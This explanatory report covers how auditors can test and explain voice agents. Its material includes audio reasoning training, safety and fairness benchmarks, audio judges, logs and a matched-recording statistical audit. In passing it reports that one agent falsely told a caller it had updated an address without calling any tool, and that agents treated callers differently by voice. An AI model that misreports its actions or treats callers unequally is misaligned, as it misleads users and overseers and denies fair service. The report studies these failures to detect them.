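Longer written reasoning usually helps models with mathematics and programming, but researchers had found that it often made audio-language models less accurate. In the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company StepFun argues that the models were reasoning about words instead of sound. A model asked why a song was sad might point to lyrics about sadness rather than the minor key or falling melody. StepFun attributes this to training on reasoning examples that came from text models.

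The remedy was to train the model repeatedly on the better examples of its own reasoning. The developers chose questions that required attention to features such as pitch, rhythm or timbre, and had the model write several answers to each. They kept reasoning that mentioned these features, made sense and led to the correct answer where one was known. After training the model on these examples, they used reinforcement learning, with 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.2 for writing any reasoning. Without the reward for writing reasoning, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500, and accuracy on MMAU was 76.5% instead of 77.7%.

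Step-Audio-R1 averaged 83.6% on five benchmarks, against 68.3% for StepFun's previous model. The largest gain, from 59.1% to 98.7%, was on Big Bench Audio, which consists of spoken logic problems that a model could solve from a transcript. On MMAU, which covers music and everyday sounds as well as speech, it scored slightly lower than the previous model (77.7% against 78.0%). The training made long reasoning more useful, but these scores are weak evidence that the reasoning depends on sound. Selecting reasoning that mentions a minor key teaches a model to mention minor keys, but not necessarily to detect them, and the reinforcement stage rewarded the presence of reasoning without checking it against the audio.

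Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed an automatic way to score such reasoning and applied it to nine models. The method measures, among other things, whether the sounds a model names match the recording, whether each step follows from the last, and how many words relate to audio. They found that one model labelled a speaker's accent correctly and then justified the label by repeating it. But the scores come from the finished text and other models' assessments of it. Li and colleagues classify some reasoning as "decoration" with no effect on the answer, which only an intervention like those of Mousavi and colleagues could establish.

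Another approach checks the reasoning against separate measurements. In *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering*, Olev and Alumäe (2026) had a text model compare the observations of two audio-language models with the output of 25 acoustic tools. Their system won the agent track of a 2026 competition that scored the quality of reasoning. Such tools could confirm that a caller paused before saying "yes", but not that the pause influenced a voice agent.

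Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) share StepFun's concern about reasoning built from text. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, they trained a model to reason in internal vectors derived from the sound instead of in words. It was more accurate than a model that reasons in writing, by 2.7 points on a smaller version of MMAU and by 9.1 points on MMAR, another benchmark. An auditor of such a model would have no written steps to read and would have to rely on probes and patching.

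## What tests of voice agents show, and what an auditor can use

Companies rarely release the weights of the voice agents they sell, so the bank's auditor would more likely start with published tests of these agents, then run new tests through the interface callers use.

### The agents of late 2026

Many of the newest voice agents are full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they speak. The leading models change quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026, and its selling points include faster speech and live translation (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). It succeeds Gemini 3.8 Live, which dates only from September (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*). OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, released in July, holds the conversation itself but can pass harder work to another model.

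The table shows early December results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, with one older model for comparison. τ-Voice 2.0 measures how many customer-service problems an agent solves, and Big Bench Audio tests logic with spoken questions.

| Model | Overall index | τ-Voice 2.0 | Big Bench Audio | Seconds before it speaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
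| Phonic 1.1 | 90.1 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 71.6% | 98.5% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 4 Live | 84.7 | 75.0% | 98.3% | 0.39 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.3 | 74.5% | 90.1% | 1.34 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (February 2026) | 68.8 | 38.8% | 81.4% | 0.81 |

Small gaps near the top of the index mean little, partly because GPT-Live-1 ran with a different simulated caller and extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool use to its back-end model. The index's formula has also changed. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-Realtime-2 at 77.2, the plain average of its results for reasoning, turn-taking and customer service. Artificial Analysis has since dropped turn-taking and added users' preferences and success rates, and the same model now scores 72.5. Its current results on the three original tests still average 77.2, so the new formula accounts for the whole drop.

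### What the makers document

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two sets of safety tests. The first uses recordings from real users, chosen because OpenAI's earlier voice models had handled similar cases badly. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on requests for illicit help, up from its predecessor's 0.74, but its score for discouraging emotional reliance was 0.82, down from 0.88, which OpenAI says is not a statistically significant change. The second uses synthesised speech, and GPT-Live-1 did better than its predecessor in all eight categories.

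These tests mostly cover what people say. OpenAI says it transcribed the real recordings before generating the model's responses. If the model received only the transcripts, the test couldn't detect a response that depended on the caller's voice. Outside and in-house testers tried child-like voices, speaker identification and altered audio, but the card gives no scores for those tests. The card also doesn't mention Astra, so its results may not apply to the version on the leaderboard.

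Google's documentation is spread over many cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, updated on 24 September. An earlier one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, gives auditors useful warnings about the live translator, which can misidentify languages spoken with non-native accents, fail to filter out background noise, and change the gender of the voice it produces. By contrast, the March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the known limitations in the card for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model.

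Many developers publish little about safety testing. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of 38 instruction-following speech models. Only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that specified its languages, and only three of those were tested in any language besides English. The documentation for three more discussed safety without naming the languages tested. Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but an auditor can't rely on those.

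Savoldi and colleagues also built a benchmark, RedVox, from harmful and stereotyped requests that volunteers recorded in five languages. Some items contain a spoken request, and others pair a written request with silence or noise. Among eight models, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.1% for GPT-Realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral. The average share was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages.

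GPT-Realtime-2 looks safest, but another 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it misunderstood the request. A bank that looked only at the unsafe rate would count those misunderstandings as good behaviour.

### Whether agents complete the task

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A language model with a synthesised voice played the customer. An agent passed a task if the company's database ended up in the correct state and the agent had given the customer the required information.

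GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with accents, noise, interruptions and a poor phone line. Speech explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5 can reason at length before replying, while a voice agent has about a second. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, solved 54%, just three points more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

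The researchers then added each difficulty separately to the 114 shop tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything added | 30% | 45% | 39% |

With 114 tasks, each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so xAI's small rise when customers interrupted could easily be chance. Its 18-point fall with accents is much less likely to be chance. The accents came from synthesised voices, so Ray and colleagues treat this result as indicative only. It is still more useful to an auditor than a heat map, because it shows that changing how callers sound changes whether they get help.

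Two raters examined 91 failed calls. The agent, rather than the simulated customer, made the first serious mistake in 79% of failures on tasks that were hard even with clean audio, and in 90% of failures on tasks that became hard under realistic conditions. Agents often failed to verify customers because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out.

OpenAI's agent answered every caller but correctly ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response, such as coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else in the room. Google's agent correctly ignored 54% of them, and xAI's ignored 57%. An agent that responds to nearly everything is a bad choice for a caller with a television on, although the remarks in this test came from the caller, not a television.

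Voice agents have improved a lot since then. On τ-Voice 2.0, Phonic 1.1 solves 82.8% of tasks, more than twice the 38.8% solved by GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model in this study. GPT-5's 85% in text comes from the original benchmark, so these scores don't show that speech has caught up with text.

A high average score can also hide a failure that a bank couldn't accept, such as an agent sometimes moving money without the caller's consent. For medical voice systems, *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes naming critical failures in advance and blocking a release if any one of them occurs, however good the average. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, but the same rule would suit a bank's voice agent.

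### Whether agents act on who is speaking

A child and an adult can ask the same question about changing a light bulb, and a good agent would answer them differently. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with requests whose words are harmless, so any reason for caution comes from the voice or the surroundings. The speaker might be a child, sound angry, slur their words, or ask about a private medical condition while other people are audible. The full benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese.

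An agent may fail such a test because it can't produce the right response, because it doesn't detect the cue in the voice, or because it detects the cue but responds as usual. The researchers separate these cases by writing the cue into the transcript ("the speaker is a child") and by asking the model directly whether the speaker is a child or an adult. Leading models usually passed both checks but still answered the spoken request as if an adult had asked.

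Each prompt also gave the models a hint that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the delivery or background sounds. Most of the recordings were synthesised, but the main results held for human speech too.

This matches the evidence from inside smaller models, where tone of voice was often present in the activations but had little effect on the answer. However, a model that answers the direct question correctly may not have detected the child's voice when it explained how to change the bulb. Chen and colleagues' patching results suggest that options such as "male" in a prompt can lead a model to retrieve the relevant sound. The words "child or adult" might do the same, so the model might pick up the cue only when asked about it.

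The scoring also gives credit only to responses that acknowledge the cue, so an agent that gave a child safer advice without mentioning the child's age would get none.

To test fairness, Wang and colleagues compare two speakers who read the same script and differ in one respect, such as accent. A fair model should treat them alike, but models did this less reliably when they heard the difference than when they read about it. The bank's agent could therefore pass a written test of equal treatment and still treat callers unequally.

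### Why a transcript is not enough

An auditor needs timestamps to tell whether the agent ignored the caller or acted too soon, and the bank would need to fix a different fault in each case. Suppose the transcript of the disputed call reads "Yes. Wait." followed by "Your transfer is complete." The agent may have ordered the transfer after the caller said "wait." Or the caller may have said "yes" at 12.0 seconds and "wait" at 12.6, when the agent had already ordered the transfer at 12.3 and couldn't undo it.

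*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the commitment boundary as the point where a tentative interpretation becomes a plan, a stored fact or an executable request. A full-duplex agent can cross it while the caller is still talking. The paper also treats choosing an action, carrying it out and checking that it had the intended effect as separate steps.

An agent's own statements aren't enough to establish what it did. In one of Ray and colleagues' calls, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. An agent may also complete an action without reporting it. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, point out that interrupting an agent's speech doesn't necessarily stop an action already under way.

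Negi and colleagues surveyed 91 evaluations of voice agents, and only 13 of them checked the state of an outside system or a record of executed actions. In one published report they audited, the agent scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools but got the complete tool call right only 33.0% of the time. A bank's agent making this kind of error might correctly choose "transfer" and then enter the wrong account number.

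Transcripts also lose information about the sound. They may omit a hesitation or background television noise, or attribute a "yes" from the television to the caller. In a speech-to-speech agent, the transcript may also come from a separate recogniser, so it may differ from the agent's interpretation of the audio. To investigate a complaint, the auditor would need timed audio from both sides, every tool call with its details, the account records from before and after the conversation, and the agent's exact version and instructions.

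### Audio models as judges

Reviewing thousands of calls by hand takes too long, so researchers often use another model to grade them. If that model takes the audio as input, it could in principle detect what a transcript leaves out.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on synthetic conversations. They took 100 harmless dialogues and made 24,000 versions, each with one turn replaced by something unsafe at one of five levels of severity. Six audio-language models then rated the dialogues' safety from the transcript, the audio or both.

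To check the material, five people each listened to and rated 160 dialogues. On average they recognised 97% of the unsafe ones, but they also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe. Audio gave the model judges some evidence that the transcript lacked, but giving a judge both didn't always help. Some judges' verdicts depended mostly on the transcript, and for others the two sources interfered with each other.

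The judges' scores also depended slightly on how the speech was made. When the researchers resynthesised a harmless turn with the same words, safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor comparing real calls with synthesised ones could mistake this rise for a difference in the agent's behaviour. Huo and colleagues had found a similar weakness in judges of speech quality, which favoured louder copies of the same recording.

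The unsafe turns in this benchmark contain unsafe words, so it can't show whether a judge would notice that harmless words had come from a child. Savoldi and colleagues considered audio judges too weak, so they gave GPT-5.5 transcripts of the requests along with the models' responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on whether a response was safe about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.79 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

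For many questions, a text judge is the better choice. If an auditor wants to know whether an agent treats two voices differently, a judge that reads only the agent's reply can't be biased by the caller's voice. To find out whether a transfer went through, the auditor can check the account. An audio judge is worth trying when the answer depends on sound, such as whether a caller seemed confused, but people should first grade a sample of the same kind of calls to measure the judge's errors.

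### What each level of access allows

Which explanations an auditor can produce depends on what the company provides and how it built the agent.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface only | Send edited or matched recordings and compare the agent's actions; ask for its reasons | What the agent passes between its parts; anything inside its models |
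| Recordings and logs | Establish what happened and when; find suspicious patterns in real calls; check each stage of a chain | Causes inside a model |
| Weights | Compute saliency maps, train probes, patch activations, look for features | Proof that a map or feature name is right without further tests |

Most audits of closed agents won't include a saliency map. Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation require access to the model's internals. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only outputs, but they work best with a score, and a caller sees only whether the agent made the transfer.

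The auditor could estimate a score by running each version of a recording 100 times, which gives its transfer rate to within about ten percentage points. Occluding each of 20 segments in a 30-second excerpt would then take 2,100 runs, including 100 of the original, or 17.5 hours of audio. That is feasible for one important dispute, but small effects would be indistinguishable from random variation, and the map would miss words that can substitute for each other.

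If an auditor edits the caller's first sentence and the agent's reply changes, the rest of the recorded call no longer makes sense. To avoid this, the auditor would have to restore the conversation to the moment before the agent's decision and change only what came next, which a closed interface may not allow.

Logs are most informative for agents built as chains. Xu and colleagues note that these agents' intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate. If the log shows that the transcriber wrote "yes" when the caller said "yet", the auditor has found the fault without interpreting a neural network. A caller's accent can still affect a chain by causing transcription errors, even though the language model receives only words.

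A speech-to-speech model has no such checkpoint. GPT-Live-1 has a partial one when it delegates a task, because a log of what it passed to the other model would show what information that model received. If it passed only the words "customer confirms transfer", the back-end model received no sign that the caller hesitated, and the auditor should concentrate on the voice model.

Logs alone rarely establish causes. Callers with one accent may get more refusals because they call about different things or have worse phone connections. The auditor has to control the recordings to rule this out.

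An auditor with access to a model's weights can use every method in the earlier sections, but the problems with those methods remain. Maps can change between training runs, and tampering can alter them without changing the model's answer. A company that won't release its weights could run an agreed experiment itself on recordings the auditor supplies.

### An audit with matched recordings

Suppose the auditor writes 500 legitimate requests and records each in two voices, with identical words. The agent refuses 40 requests only in the first voice, 15 only in the second, and 60 in both.

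| | Second voice refused | Second voice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First voice refused | 60 | 40 |
| First voice accepted | 15 | 385 |

The 445 requests with the same outcome in both voices reveal nothing about which voice gets more refusals. If the voice made no difference, the other 55 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that. With $b=40$, $c=15$ and a correction for working with whole numbers,

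$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(25-1)^2}{55}\approx10.5$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.001. If the voice had no effect on refusals, an imbalance at least this large would turn up in roughly one audit in 800.

The agent refused 100 of 500 requests in the first voice and 75 of 500 in the second, a difference of five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points. Matching the requests makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had treated the requests as unrelated, the p-value would have been about 0.04.

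Randomness in the agent's answers is unlikely to explain the result, because random changes would go in both directions equally often. But a change in the agent could explain it if, for example, the auditor sent all the first-voice recordings on Monday and the company updated the model overnight. Sending the recordings for both voices in random order prevents this. The 500 requests also need to differ substantially, because 50 versions each of ten sentences would provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

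With those precautions, the test is good evidence that something about the first set of recordings caused more refusals. The words were the same, so they can't be the cause, but it could be the speaker's accent, pitch, speed or loudness, a noisier microphone, or an artefact of speech synthesis. The agent might have understood the first voice perfectly and treated it worse, or it might have refused because it misheard account numbers.

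Two voices also can't represent two groups of people. If one speaker is a woman and the other a man, the result shows a difference between those two speakers. To compare women and men in general, the auditor would need many speakers of each gender. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by using 48 versions of each request that vary in gender, accent and emotion. The voices are synthesised, so an auditor would also want human recordings.

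Further tests through the interface can narrow down the cause. The auditor could match the recordings for loudness and speed, then use voice conversion to change the pitch while keeping the timing. Asking the agent to repeat each request would show whether it recognized the words correctly. Sending the same recording twice would show how often the agent's response varies by chance. That variation might account for many of the 15 cases in the opposite direction.

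If the difference persists and the company grants access to the weights, the auditor can use activation patching between the matched recordings. The auditor would first rerun the 40 requests refused only in the first voice, because some of those refusals will have happened by chance. For the requests still refused only in that voice, the auditor would run the model on the first recording and replace some of its activations with those from the second. If the model then accepted the request, the replaced activations carried the difference between the recordings that led to the refusal.

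Using the second voice as the source avoids the odd responses that silence can cause. The recordings should have the same timing, or a patch could put part of one word in the middle of another. As a control, the experimenter would patch in activations from another recording of the first voice saying the same words. If that removed the refusals just as often, the patch would probably be disrupting the model rather than changing the voice. The experimenter would also patch in the opposite direction, to see whether the first voice's activations made the model refuse requests it had accepted in the second voice.

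A successful patch at the encoder's output would confirm that the refusal depends on what the language model receives from the audio, but it would replace the words and the voice together. To separate them, the experimenter could first use probes to check whether the model represented the account number correctly in both recordings. If it did, misheard digits would be an unlikely explanation. The experimenter could then shift the activations that distinguish the two voices, leaving those that encode the number unchanged, and see whether the refusals stopped.
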